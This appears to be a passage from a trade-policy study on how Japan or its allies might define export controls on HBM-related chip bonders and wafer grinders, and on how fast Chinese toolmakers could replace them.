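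If Japan added grinders to its own export control list, the sovereignty objection to controlling them would no longer apply. Disco would still lose sales, and Chinese retaliation could become more likely, because Tokyo could no longer tell Beijing that the United States had forced it to act.

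## Can a rule separate memory-stacking tools from tools for image sensors and power chips?

The obvious ways to define grinders in a Japanese rule would cover too many machines, because chipmakers use the same ones to thin wafers for HBM, phone cameras and the power chips that drive electric motors. Bonders raise a similar problem because they also assemble processors and image sensors. If governments required a licence for all of these machines, exporters would need permission to supply makers of cars, cameras and bank cards.

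Control lists normally separate uses by setting a technical threshold, so that only the most capable machines need a licence. That works when the use that worries officials demands a better machine than civilian uses do. The dual-use objection is strongest when civilian uses are more demanding. Some power chips are thinner than HBM chips, and image-sensor makers align their wafers more precisely than memory stacking requires. A performance threshold could therefore restrict tools for making image sensors while leaving tools for stacking memory uncontrolled.

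### Who buys each machine

Yole Group gives a rough idea of each market's size. The bonder figures below come from Saroha's *Heterogeneous integration at scale* (2026), and the thinning figures come from Yole Group's *Advanced packaging is the engine driving back‑end equipment growth*.

| Tool | Sales in 2025 | Forecast for 2030 | Main uses now | HBM's part in current sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
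| TC bonders | $850 million | $1.3 billion | HBM, AI and server processors | Probably the largest use |
| Chip-to-wafer hybrid bonders | $150 million | $600 million | Stacked processors, optical chips | Very small |
| Permanent wafer bonders | $500 million | $800 million | Image sensors, flash memory | Very small |
| Thinning tools | $582 million | $845 million | Most kinds of chip | Unclear |

TC bonders are the tools most closely tied to HBM. Yole Group's *Back-End equipment market monitor* calls thermocompression bonding the "near-term volume anchor for HBM". Most other TC bonder sales are for processors. Chipmakers use TC bonders when the contacts are too close together for cheaper flip-chip bonders, which place a chip face-down on its solder bumps before an oven melts them.

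Kulicke and Soffa forecast more than $100 million in TC bonder revenue for 2026, which suggests a minimum for uses other than memory stacking. The company expected HBM to reach volume production mostly in 2027, so most of that revenue probably comes from processors. The $100 million is about 11 per cent of the $920 million that Yole's growth rate implies for the whole market in 2026.

Hybrid bonding has a much weaker connection to HBM today. Saroha lists image sensors and 3D NAND flash as the current products of wafer-to-wafer bonding, which joins two whole, uncut wafers. Chip-to-wafer bonding, which places chips one at a time, is used for stacked processors, optical links and radio chips. HBM appears only in Saroha's list for 2031. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) relays an industry claim that SK Hynix has ordered a single hybrid bonding system for mass production, its first, at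 about $15 million.

Grinders have the widest range of customers. In 2020, Yole Développement's *Memory, CIS, and power electronics are driving the wafer thinning equipment market* described growth from 100 million to more than 135 million thinned wafers, with memory, image sensors and power chips as the main causes. The best recent evidence comes from the market leader. Disco's *FY2025 Third Quarter Financial Results* (2026) breaks down its grinder shipments by use, and weighting the three quarters from April to December 2025 by their size gives these shares:

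| Use of Disco's grinders | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Integrated circuits, including HBM | 73% |
| Other semiconductors, mainly power chips | 12% |
| Making blank wafers | 7% |
| Optical semiconductors | 4% |
| Outside semiconductors | 4% |

At least 27 per cent of the grinders therefore went to buyers who were not making HBM. The true share must be a good deal higher, because the first row also includes processors, flash and ordinary DRAM. Disco does not report HBM separately, though it attributes the growth in that row mainly to generative AI.

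The power-chip share is also unusually low now. It was 27 to 31 per cent in the middle of 2024, and Disco's *Top Message* attributes weak demand since then to slow sales of electric vehicles. If those sales recover, a control on grinders will affect more civilian buyers than the 2025 figures suggest.

Yole's estimate for thinning tools looks too small to cover the whole market. Disco's grinder shipments over those nine months come to about ¥92 billion, or $600 million at the exchange rate the company uses. That is more than Yole's full-year estimate for all suppliers combined. Yole may be counting only grinders for packaging. An official who used its figure to judge the harm from a control would probably underestimate that harm.

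The evidence for China is thinner. Factories there, including foreign-owned ones, accounted for 28 to 34 per cent of Disco's sales in each of the three quarters. Envalith, a company-data site, puts the latest full-year figure at ¥135 billion, or 30.9 per cent. Both sets of figures cover saws, blades and servicing as well as grinders, and neither shows what the buyers make. But the AI boom that lifted Disco's sales has been mostly in Taiwanese and Korean factories, and China makes little HBM so far. HBM therefore almost certainly accounts for a smaller share of grinder purchases in China than it does worldwide.

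### The specifications side by side

HBM makers' requirements are easy to find but not always consistent. Tom's Hardware reports that SK Hynix thins the chips for sixteen-high HBM4 to around 50 micrometres. That can't be quite right, because sixteen memory chips and a base chip of that thickness would make a stack 850 micrometres high, over the 775-micrometre limit. The same article later refers to chips thinner than 50 micrometres, which fits the limit better.

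Sources also disagree about the spacing of the contacts. SK Hynix gives 30 micrometres for its current solder bumps, while Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) gives 10 micrometres for HBM4. SK Hynix's figure is more reliable because it comes from the manufacturer's own slides. The difference matters for drafting a rule, because a control on bonders for contacts 10 micrometres apart or less would miss every solder-based HBM machine.

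Power chips can be even thinner. In many of them, current flows from front to back, so a thinner chip wastes less energy. The German chipmaker Infineon announced in October 2024 that it could process 300-millimetre power wafers 20 micrometres thick, and said advanced power wafers are usually 40 to 60 micrometres thick.

The light-sensing layer of an image sensor is thinner still. The maker bonds the sensor wafer face-down to a second wafer, then removes almost all of the sensor wafer's silicon from behind, leaving a few micrometres so that light can reach the pixels. The second wafer stays on permanently and keeps the thin layer from breaking.

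| Specification | HBM | Image sensors | Power chips | Where they overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer diameter | 300 mm | Mostly 300 mm | 150 to 300 mm | All three, at 300 mm |
| Final silicon thickness | About 35 to 50 µm | A few µm | 20 to 60 µm | HBM and power chips |
| Support during thinning | Temporary carrier | Second wafer, bonded permanently | Temporary carrier, or a thick rim left on the wafer | HBM and some power chips |
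| Joining method | Chip onto chip | Wafer onto wafer | Chip onto a metal frame or board | None |
| Contact spacing | 30 µm with solder, under 18 µm with hybrid bonding | Usually under 10 µm; 0.2 µm in wafer-bonding research | Far wider | Image sensors and future HBM, in part |
| Placement accuracy | 1 to 2 µm with solder, about 0.2 µm with hybrid bonding | Under 0.04 µm in wafer-bonding research | Far looser | None; image sensors need the better figure |

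The rows about joining separate HBM from the other two products fairly well. The rows about thinning do not.

A limit on thickness variation would not help much either, because the civilian products seem to need uniform wafers at least as much as HBM does. If every chip in a sixteen-high stack were 1 micrometre too thick, the stack would grow by about 2 per cent of its permitted height. The same error in a 20-micrometre power chip changes the thickness of silicon the current must cross by 5 per cent. In an image sensor it could be a quarter of the layer's thickness, although a final etch, not the grinder, usually sets that thickness.

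### A trial definition for TC bonders

Suppose officials drafted a rule for any machine that meets four conditions:

- it places individual chips on other chips or on a 300-millimetre wafer
- it places them to within 2 micrometres
- it applies heat and force while joining them
- it can join contacts spaced 40 micrometres apart or less

The definition separates memory-stacking tools from tools for image sensors and power chips, because image-sensor makers don't need a machine that meets it to join their wafers, and power-chip makers don't need contacts that close together.

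The rule works much less well for separating memory tools from processor tools. Saroha gives 20 to 80 micrometres as the typical contact spacing for TC bonding in both HBM and processor packages, so a spacing limit can't distinguish them. *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* (Chiang, 2026) reports that Hanmi showed two HBM machines at a Korean trade fair in October, along with five systems for 2.5D packaging. If all five meet the rule's accuracy and spacing figures, the rule would cover them as well as the two HBM machines it is aimed at.

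Chip size may not reliably tell these machines apart. ZDNet Korea says one of Hanmi's 2.5D bonders handles chips up to 40 millimetres on each side, while an HBM chip is about a centimetre across. But a machine built for large chips may also be able to place small ones, and Hanmi's wide TC bonder shows that HBM chips are getting bigger.

People who want to slow China's AI industry would not mind a rule that also covers 2.5D machines, since these assemble AI accelerators. The buyers with a real grievance are the firms that package chips for laptops, ordinary servers and network equipment, a narrower group than the dual-use objection usually suggests.

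The definition also misses some machines that can make HBM. SK Hynix melts all the joints in a stack at once, so the machine that places its chips does not have to press and heat each joint to completion. Yole still classes the process as thermocompression bonding. SK Hynix holds around 70 per cent of Nvidia's HBM orders for the Vera Rubin generation, according to a January report that Tom's Hardware cites. It will stack all of that memory this way. An exporter might therefore argue that a precise placing machine without a strong press falls outside the rule, even though it suits SK Hynix's method.

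Some flip-chip bonders may be close to being able to stack memory chips. Hanmi launched one in June for AI processors and hopes to sell it to contract chipmakers and packaging companies (Wang, 2026, *Hanmi targets advanced packaging market with FC Bonder 3.5*). It is uncertain whether this machine could place thin DRAM chips accurately enough. Officials could cover such machines by dropping the condition about heat and force, but the rule would then also cover accurate flip-chip bonders for ordinary processors.

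The rule would also miss older TC bonders, such as a machine accurate to 3 micrometres. SemiAnalysis has argued that factories can run older bonders more slowly at little extra cost. A looser accuracy limit would cover those machines, but also more of the processor industry.

### Hybrid bonders are easier to tell apart

A rule can best sort hybrid bonders by whether they handle whole wafers or single chips. Makers of image sensors or flash join two wafers in one step and usually have no use for a machine that places chips one by one. HBM makers want to place chips singly because they can test them first and leave out the bad ones.

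Alignment accuracy is a poor way to separate these tools. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues, 2026) gives a specified alignment error of less than 200 nanometres for Besi's Chameo, a leading chip-to-wafer machine. The Belgian research centre imec and EV Group got below 40 nanometres in May when bonding whole wafers. A rule limited to machines more accurate than 100 nanometres would cover the best image-sensor bonders and exclude Besi's standard product. Contact spacing is a poor test too, because SK Hynix expects hybrid bonding to bring HBM contact spacing below 18 micrometres, while TSMC already joins processors at 6 and Intel at 9.

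A usable definition might cover any machine that places individual chips on a 300-millimetre wafer for hybrid bonding, with an error of no more than 500 nanometres. It would include the Chameo and the Kinex, which Besi makes with Applied Materials. It would exclude the wafer bonders used to make camera chips and flash memory, and the market for those bonders was more than three times as large in 2025. Besides stacked memory, the rule would mainly affect optical chips and stacked processors such as AMD's and Intel's.

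Chinese buyers have some reason to want these machines for AI too. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese researchers see hybrid bonding as a way to get competitive performance from older chips, by stacking 14-nanometre processors with Chinese DRAM. No Chinese foundry has yet shown it can mass-produce these stacked chips. As with TC bonders, advocates of controls would be glad to stop a good part of what the definition covers by accident.

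Whole-wafer bonding still leaves a gap. Woychik and colleagues, some of whom work for Besi, describe it as attractive for certain kinds of memory stacking, and show a stack of eight wafers, each only 14 micrometres thick. The drawback is that a bad chip on any wafer can spoil the stack it belongs to. If 95 per cent of the chips on each wafer work and the faults fall at random, the share of twelve-high stacks with no bad memory chip is

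0.95¹² ≈ 54 per cent

At 90 per cent it falls to 28 per cent. A Chinese firm that owned wafer bonders for flash or image sensors could take this route, but it would throw away a large part of its DRAM. To close the gap, officials would have to control wafer bonders too, and the dual-use objection would then apply in full again.

### A trial definition for grinders

The natural rule for grinders covers machines that can thin a 300-millimetre wafer to 50 micrometres or less while it sits on a carrier. HBM grinders meet that description. So could grinders for at least five other groups of products:

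- power chips on 300-millimetre wafers
- image sensors, because a grinder that accepts a wafer on a carrier can usually accept a bonded pair
- flash memory that manufacturers stack in phones and solid-state drives
- ordinary DRAM in thin packages for phones
- chips for smart cards, which have to fit inside the plastic and survive bending

A rule could partly separate these tools by wafer size. Many power chips, including nearly all silicon carbide ones, are made on 150- or 200-millimetre wafers, so a rule covering only tools that handle 300-millimetre wafers would spare grinders limited to the smaller sizes. But the newest power-chip plants use 300-millimetre wafers too.

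Lowering the thickness limit would make the rule worse at separating memory tools from power-chip tools. A limit of 30 micrometres would still cover a grinder for Infineon's thinnest wafers, but it would miss one that can only thin wafers to 36 micrometres, the thickness of the chips in a sixteen-high HBM4 stack.

Even 50 micrometres may be too strict to catch the memory that China is trying to make. HBM3 had a height limit of 720 micrometres. With eight memory chips, a base chip and the same illustrative 10 micrometres for each solder joint, each chip could be as thick as

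(720 − 80) ÷ 9 ≈ 71 micrometres

A grinder that could thin wafers only to 60 micrometres would be good enough for that product and fall outside the rule. Officials could raise the threshold to 75 micrometres, or to the 100 already in the American list's entry for back-of-wafer equipment, but each increase would bring more tools for ordinary chips under the rule.

A factory could also grind wafers to 60 micrometres on an uncontrolled machine, then thin them further by polishing or etching, though this would be slower and more expensive. Toolmakers might sell a model that stops just above the limit, as the House Select Committee on the CCP fears they do with other thresholds. For a grinder, this could require only a change to a software setting.

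### A height limit that may move

The height limit that determines how thin HBM chips must be could soon change. JEDEC last raised the limit for HBM4, from 720 to 775 micrometres. TechPowerUp's *JEDEC Agrees to Relax HBM4 Package Thickness* (2024) reported the decision in March 2024, so Tom's Hardware is wrong to date it to January 2026.

In March 2026, ZDNet Korea's *차세대 HBM '두께 완화' 본격화…삼성·SK 본딩 기술 향방은* reported that JEDEC's members were discussing heights of 825 to 900 micrometres or more for stacks of twenty memory chips. By July they were discussing 1,000 micrometres for HBM5, according to *Hybrid Bonding Was HBM4's Headline Upgrade* (Zafar, 2026). All of these numbers come from the press and unnamed industry sources. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* notes that JEDEC's own announcement of HBM4 gives no height.

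The height limit exists because a processor wafer is about 775 micrometres thick, and a taller memory stack would rise above the processor and obstruct the cooling plate. TSMC plans to stack processors on one another, which would add tens of micrometres to that side of the package and allow taller memory stacks too. Memory makers like the idea because they could keep using their current machines for longer.

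More height means thicker chips. The table uses the same assumption of 10 micrometres for each joint.

| Height limit | 12 memory chips | 16 memory chips | 20 memory chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 775 µm | 50 µm | 36 µm | 27 µm |
| 825 µm | 54 µm | 39 µm | 30 µm |
| 900 µm | 60 µm | 44 µm | 33 µm |
| 1,000 µm | 68 µm | 49 µm | 38 µm |

The assumed joint thickness of ten micrometres is probably slightly too high. SK Hynix says that removing the solder bumps would allow chips in a twenty-high stack to be up to 24 per cent thicker, which implies joints of about 7.5 micrometres under the present limit. Thinner joints would raise every number in the table slightly.

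Twelve-chip stacks are the awkward case for a rule set at 50 micrometres, because their chips are already at about that thickness and would be clearly outside the rule if the stack were 900 micrometres tall. Twelve layers could stay common for some time. A ZDNet source said that talks about sixteen-high stacks were inactive and that even HBM4E might remain at twelve. HBM chips could therefore get thicker while power chips get thinner.

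Chinese firms might not have to wait for JEDEC to allow taller stacks. A memory maker that sold only to Chinese accelerator designers could agree on a greater height with them, provided the designers adapted the processor package and cooling to match. Nothing suggests that CXMT plans this, but it would be a cheap way around a thickness limit.

A higher limit would also delay hybrid bonding. SK Hynix has ruled it out for HBM4E, which leaves HBM5 as the earliest generation. The research firm Counterpoint expects full-scale use around 2029 or 2030. Herald Economy's *HBM 수율·수명 충족해야 하이브리드 본딩 도입* (2026) reports that SK Hynix's Kim Ji-hoon said in September that the company would not adopt the method without a yield of 90 to 98 per cent and a working life of three to five years. *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* (Chiang, 2026) reports that process control and cost could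 delay hybrid bonding beyond the start of HBM5.

Samsung is more eager to adopt hybrid bonding and may use it in some sixteen-high HBM4E stacks, so the adoption date is not settled. Zafar reports that a later version, HBM5E, will have so many contacts that manufacturers will need hybrid bonding whatever the height limit.

### Licensing the buyer instead of the machine

Supporters of controls can reply that officials don't need a perfect threshold. Officials can put a broad range of machines on the list and decide each licence application by who the buyer is, or leave the machines off the list and restrict sales only to firms that make HBM. A company that makes only power chips would get its grinder either way, though under the first system it would have to wait for a licence.

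The wait for approval might be tolerable. Disco ships about ¥123 billion of grinders a year. Assuming that China takes 31 per cent of them, the same as its share of the company's total sales, and that a grinder costs between ¥100 million and ¥200 million, Chinese buyers order roughly 190 to 380 machines a year. The US government once estimated that the Korean-owned plants in China alone would need about 1,000 approvals a year, so the load on Japanese officials would be heavy but not unreasonable.

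Licensing by buyer is difficult when firms make both kinds of chip. CXMT makes ordinary DRAM for phones and computers and is also trying to make HBM. JCET and Tongfu, which are preparing to stack CXMT's wafers, package chips for a large part of Chinese industry. Wuhan Xinxin produces image sensors and flash, and Reuters reported in May 2024 that it was also building a plant for 3,000 HBM wafers a month. Refusing licenses to these firms hurts civilian production, but if officials approve machines for civilian work only, someone has to check how they are used.

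How well anyone could check a tool's use depends on the tool, but it seems feasible for a TC bonder. The toolmaker's engineers install the machine and tune it to a particular product, so they would normally know whether it was stacking DRAM. Few other products need a dozen or more thin chips stacked in this way, and officials could ask the supplier to report any change of use. A countrywide licence requirement for TC bonders would not affect image sensors and power chips. If licences were normally granted for processor packaging at firms that stack no memory, the burden would fall on processor packaging at firms that do both. The definition would have to include machines that place chips for their solder to be melted later, or it would not cover SK Hynix's method.

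Hybrid bonders need even less policing for now, because few Chinese firms would buy the chip-to-wafer type for purely civilian products. Of the three rules, one limited to that type separates the tools most clearly, as long as officials accept that whole-wafer stacking remains possible. Its weakness is that it would restrict processors and optical chips now but may not affect HBM before 2029. Until then, officials would have to justify the rule by its effect on processors or accept it as an early precaution.

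Neither a threshold nor a conditional licence works for grinders, because an operator can switch from phone memory to HBM by loading a different recipe, and an inspector who visited the next day would see only an ordinary grinder. Officials can realistically only choose whether to allow sales to a whole plant. Refusing grinders to a site such as Xinfeng's, which works almost entirely for CXMT, would do limited harm to unrelated industries. At a large JCET or Tongfu plant, a refusal would also hold up chips for phones, cars and household appliances, and officials would have to decide that restricting HBM justified the disruption.

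## Would Chinese firms replace the tools with their own?

A memory maker that can't buy a foreign bonder or grinder may be able to buy a Chinese one. Opponents of controls base two arguments on this and often don't distinguish between them. One is that Chinese tools are already good enough, so a control would achieve nothing. The other is that Chinese tools are not good enough yet, but a control would give Chinese toolmakers the customers and money to improve them sooner.

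The claim that Chinese firms can already replace a tool conflicts with the claim that a control would hasten its replacement. If a Chinese grinder already does everything a memory maker needs, a control would do little to speed up its development. So if a control would speed it up, the memory maker must still depend on something that only foreign firms sell, and would be hurt by losing it.

The arguments can be true of different tools, though, or of one tool used for different products. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a CSIS study of packaging, Whitney (2024) makes both arguments: that new controls on packaging would do little, because entry is easy and China already has factories and know-how, and that earlier American controls sped up Chinese innovation in packaging. The two are consistent as long as "packaging" means many machines. A government deciding whether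 to control one machine has to know which argument applies to it.

### Hwatsing's grinders

Chinese toolmakers announce everything from a single machine at a trade fair to hundreds in daily use. An exhibition shows only that the machine exists, while a completed trial shows that it met one customer's targets, which are rarely public. Repeat orders are better evidence, because the buyer has seen the machine work, and volume use is better still. Even a repeat order can mislead in China. The companion study on chip tools, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls: Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, reports companies' accounts that officials tell some Chinese chipmakers to buy most equipment from a "white list" of domestic suppliers.

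Among Chinese grinder makers, Hwatsing, which has plants in Tianjin and Beijing, has the best-documented progress. It shipped its first production grinder in May 2023 and claimed the machine kept thickness variation across a 300-millimetre wafer below 1 micrometre, according to 格隆匯's *華海清科(688120.SH):12英寸超精密晶圓減薄機量產機台出貨*.

Three years later the Shanghai Stock Exchange asked whether the company could sell the output of a planned factory. Hwatsing (2026) replied that it had shipped more than 20 thinning machines and had 39 on order at the end of May, with customers discussing over 60 more. Bulk orders began in 2025 and came from leading Chinese memory makers and packaging firms. The company now claims to hold thickness variation within 0.2 micrometres and to thin stacked wafers to less than 5 micrometres. It was trying to raise up to 3.8 billion yuan at the time, which gave it a reason to present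 demand favourably, but order numbers given to a stock exchange are still better evidence than a brochure.

These machines' specifications exceed what HBM needs. A chip in an eight-high HBM3 stack can be about 71 micrometres thick, so a variation of 1 micrometre is less than 2 per cent of its thickness. The specifications don't cover how many wafers the machines break or how often they stop, but customers that ordered in bulk after trials presumably found both tolerable.

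Hwatsing's grinding business is still small. It earned 121 million yuan from grinding and related tools in 2025, and puts the Chinese market for thinning machines at about 3 billion yuan, so its share was at most 4 per cent. It still ranks itself third in China, behind Disco and Tokyo Seimitsu, which suggests the two Japanese companies are far ahead. It earned another 92 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that would give it about 7 per cent of the 5 billion yuan market it expects this year.

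Hwatsing can build at most about 72 grinders a year. Chinese buyers order between 190 and 380 a year from Disco alone, on the rough price assumptions used earlier to estimate the number of licences. If Disco stopped selling to China now, Hwatsing could therefore replace between a fifth and two-fifths of those machines. Hwatsing hopes to deliver more than 120 a year once a new Shanghai plant opens in 2028.

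These totals may overstate how much a control would hurt Chinese HBM, because Beijing could send the first Chinese-made machines to memory makers before makers of power chips. Wuhan Xinxin, which plans to make HBM, is already testing a Hwatsing grinder. If memory makers were served first, a control on foreign grinders could mostly hurt civilian buyers, who are not its target.

Chinese firms are much further along in polishing. Hwatsing had shipped more than 1,000 polishing machines by April 2026 and says it supplies over 90 per cent of the polishers bought by some leading Chinese chipmakers. Its polishers are also the reference machines on some Chinese HBM packaging lines. The argument that Chinese tools are already good enough is largely right about polishers and may soon be right about grinders for HBM3.

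### Bonders: one in production, several on trial

The best evidence on hybrid bonders concerns machines that join whole wafers. Piotech, a Shenyang company better known for deposition tools, said in 2024 that its Dione 300 had passed a customer's trial in 2023 and was the first Chinese hybrid bonder in volume production (格隆匯, *拓荊科技(688072.SH):已推出兩款混合鍵合設備*). The broker Donghai Securities (东海证券, 2026) reports that Piotech's bonding business earned 96 million yuan in 2024, up about 49 per cent, and that memory, logic and image-sensor makers have adopted its products. Donghai also reports repeat orders, but it groups bonders with the machines that prepare surfaces for bonding, so customers may have reordered only the simpler preparation machines.

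Piotech (拓荆科技, 2026) says in its annual report that its bonding equipment is accurate to around a hundred nanometres. That is close to Besi's specification for placing single chips, but much less accurate than the 40 nanometres that imec and EV Group have reached with whole wafers. Piotech also acknowledges that EV Group, Tokyo Electron and a few others hold the great majority of the world market for wafer bonding.

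Memory makers mostly want hybrid bonders that place chips one at a time, and these are less mature in China. Piotech's Pleione 300 is one, and the company's annual report lists HBM as a main use but doesn't name a buyer. Naura, China's largest chip-tool company, showed another, the Qomola HPD30, in Shanghai in March. TrendForce's *Naura Reportedly Unveils Hybrid Bonding Tool at SEMICON China* (2026) cites a Chinese report that Naura is among the first companies in the country to complete a customer trial of such a bonder.

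Maxwell and U-Precision also come up often. Maxwell has reportedly developed a hybrid bonder for memory stacks, and U-Precision offers equipment for HBM packaging. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* could not establish exactly what U-Precision sells, and found no indication of how ready either company's tools are for mass production.

The evidence is weakest for TC bonders. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Domestic AI Chip Breakthrough* reproduces a promotional text saying that PrecisioNext has completed test samples of an AI-chip package with its Loong bonder. This is 2.5D packaging, which is a different job from stacking memory. The same text says mainland China depends entirely on imported equipment for such packaging, which casts doubt on whether local bonders are good enough. Another company, iSABers, makes TC and hybrid bonders. TrendForce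 reports that AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of etching tools, helped lead a funding round for iSABers. The investment suggests that the company is promising, but it doesn't show that chipmakers use its bonders in volume.

| Machine | Claimed precision | Furthest stage reported | Chinese maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polisher | Not given | Volume use, over 1,000 shipped | Hwatsing |
| Grinder | Thickness variation within 0.2 µm | Bulk orders, over 20 shipped | Hwatsing |
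| Hybrid bonder, whole wafers | Around 100 nm | Volume use, by the maker's account | Piotech |
| Hybrid bonder, single chips | Not given | Customer trial completed | Naura |
| Hybrid bonder, single chips | Around 100 nm | Product on offer, no buyer named | Piotech |
| Hybrid bonder for memory | Not given | Reported development | Maxwell |
| TC bonder | Not given | Test samples for AI-chip packages | PrecisioNext |

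The biggest omission in these descriptions is throughput. Piotech promises more output from a newer version of the Dione 300 but doesn't state how many wafers it processes an hour, and the reports on Naura's and PrecisioNext's bonders give no speeds. Slowness is a smaller problem than inaccuracy, because a factory with enough money and floor space can make up for slow machines by buying more of them.

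### How the chokepoint test would sort them

The MATCH Act would treat a tool as a chokepoint only if no Chinese firm makes it both in high volume and to the market leader's standard. Polishers would probably not qualify and would stay uncontrolled, unless officials found that those made by China's Hwatsing were clearly worse than those from Applied Materials or Ebara.

Grinders would probably pass for now because Hwatsing's volume is low, not because its machines lack capability. On the same price assumptions, Disco sells between 600 and 1,200 grinders a year worldwide, compared with at most 72 for Hwatsing. Officials might have to drop grinders from the list at a yearly review around 2028 if Hwatsing had reached its target and the officials accepted 120 a year as high volume.

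TC bonders pass easily on the public evidence. Hybrid bonders for single chips do too, though "volume" is hard to define in such a small market. Besi, the market leader, has taken orders for only a little over 150 systems in total, so a Chinese company that sold a few dozen could fairly claim to be a volume producer. Hybrid bonders for whole wafers are a less clear case. Piotech says its machine is in volume production, but its 2024 bonding revenue was only about $13 million, while Yole estimates the world market for permanent wafer bonders at $500 million in 2025.

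Officials who apply the test should be careful with Chinese toolmakers' claims about their own machines. A company raising money in Shanghai wants investors to believe that its machine is as good as Disco's, but it would gain customers if Washington believed the machine was worse and banned exports of Disco's machines to China.

### What a slightly worse bonder costs

A Chinese bonder doesn't have to match Hanmi's to be useful, but small differences multiply in a tall stack. For a machine that joins chips one at a time, the arithmetic is the same as for whole-wafer stacks, with failed joins, again assumed to fall at random, in place of faulty chips. If 99 per cent of joins succeed, the share of good twelve-chip stacks is

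0.99¹² ≈ 89 per cent

At 97 per cent success the share falls to 69 per cent, and at 95 per cent to 54 per cent.

| Success at each join | Good 8-chip stacks | Good 12-chip stacks | Good 16-chip stacks | Memory chips used per good 12-chip stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 13.5 |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% | 17.3 |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% | 22.2 |

A factory that switches from the 99 per cent machine to the 97 per cent one needs 28 per cent more memory chips to make the same number of good twelve-chip stacks. With the 95 per cent machine, it needs 64 per cent more. For eight-chip HBM3 stacks, the product China is working on now, switching to the 97 per cent machine takes 18 per cent more chips.

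The model is only approximate for CXMT, China's main memory maker. CXMT is reportedly adopting SK Hynix's all-at-once soldering for HBM3 and later generations, as Zakaria describes. Placement errors still multiply as in the table, but the solder melts in a single step that succeeds or fails for the whole stack. Faults also tend to cluster, for instance when one wafer is badly warped, and clustered faults ruin fewer stacks than the same number scattered at random.

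Experience may affect yield more than the choice of bonder does. Zakaria cites experts who thought CXMT's HBM3 yield would probably stay below 40 per cent until the second half of 2026. If the stacks had eight chips and stacking caused all the losses, a 40 per cent yield would mean that about 89 per cent of joins succeeded. CXMT could legally buy foreign bonders when those experts made their estimate, so inexperience and other problems would have lowered its yield more than switching from a bonder that succeeds on 99 per cent of joins to one that succeeds on 97 per cent.

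A buyer with a choice of machines will pay a lot to avoid ruined stacks, but a buyer without one will compare the worse machine with having no HBM at all. Since HBM makes up about half of an AI chip's production cost, a 28 per cent rise in the cost of HBM would add about 14 per cent to the cost of the whole accelerator, and a 64 per cent rise would add about 32 per cent. These are upper estimates, because some HBM costs don't rise with the number of ruined stacks. A Chinese designer that can't buy Nvidia's best chips might well pay that much.

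SMIC already accepts a low yield on the processors it makes for Huawei with older lithography machines. Industry insiders put the share of usable chips at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80, according to a December article in Hindustan Times. Reinsch and colleagues found that government pressure to meet sourcing goals can also override yield when Chinese factories choose tools.

Chinese firms can bear the extra cost more easily than the extra time. Tom's Hardware expects yields to improve more slowly if Chinese memory makers bring in all-new local equipment while they are still learning to make HBM, especially without good inspection tools. An engineer who finds a cracked stack would have to work out whether the chip, the process or an unfamiliar machine was at fault.

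### How fast Chinese toolmakers are gaining

How good Chinese toolmakers' machines are today is a separate question from whether controls speed up those firms' progress. The broker Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chip-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, Hindustan Times reports. Sources agree that the share is rising but differ widely on its size. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), puts it at 9.6 per cent in 2023, while Reinsch and colleagues put it at 40 per cent that year.

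| Year | Chinese suppliers' share of tools in China | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8% | Georgetown University's CSET |
| 2021 | Under 10% | Bernstein |
| 2022 | 21% | Reinsch and colleagues |
| 2023 | 9.6% | Allen |
| 2023 | 15% | Bernstein |
| 2023 | 40% | Reinsch and colleagues |
| 2026 | Over 25% | Bernstein |
| 2026 | 25 to 30%, four companies only | Deutsche Bank |

Allen counts the dollar value of everything bought by customers in China, including foreign-owned factories. The 40 per cent figure presumably covers something narrower, such as the number of tools or purchases by Chinese-owned factories. The 40 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with Bernstein's lower figure three years later. If Bernstein's estimates are comparable, the share rose by at least 2.5 percentage points a year from 2021 to 2023 and at least 3.3 a year after that. On those estimates, growth sped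 up modestly after the October 2022 controls.

Three Chinese toolmakers also ranked among the world's top 20 in 2025, up from one in 2022, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). TrendForce relays a report that Chinese suppliers beat a national target of 30 per cent for 2025, with etching and deposition tools above 40 per cent. But Chinese factories imported record volumes of American-branded machines through Singapore and Malaysia even as Chinese toolmakers earned record revenues, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs import record volumes of US chipmaking equipment*.

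None of these estimates gives a separate figure for bonders or grinders. Deutsche Bank's estimate covers wafer-fabrication equipment, a category that normally excludes packaging tools. The closest available figure is Hwatsing's share of thinning machines, which was at most 4 per cent in 2025, far below Bernstein's average for chip tools. Other Chinese companies also sell grinders, so the national share is somewhat higher, but thinning still looks like one of the less localised steps.

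Two CSIS studies from 2024 are the usual evidence that controls make Chinese firms "design out" American technology, or replace it with comparable products from elsewhere. Reinsch and colleagues found this in deposition, etching, process control and testing, of which only testing is a back-end step. Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded their study. Both companies would benefit from looser controls, though that doesn't discredit the study's interviews.

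Whitney found "more limited" evidence for designing out in packaging, because American firms seldom lead that market. The strongest example was silicon carbide wafers for power chips, which are a material, not a tool. Whitney does say that China has a larger share in packaging equipment than in other chip tools, and some experience with bonding. But the study treats hybrid bonding as an exception, one of two packaging technologies that are hard to acquire.

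A Chinese factory can drop an American supplier without switching to Chinese tools, because it can buy from a Japanese or Korean supplier instead. For bonders and grinders, it was probably buying from Asia or Europe already. An investor in the memory maker YMTC, whom Reinsch and colleagues quote from the Financial Times, said the company prefers to use Chinese equipment if it works, then looks outside the United States, and only then develops the tool with a supplier. A control that Korea and Japan joined would remove the second option. That is a reason to expect an allied control on bonders to speed up Chinese toolmaking more than an American one would, although it would also deny China much more.

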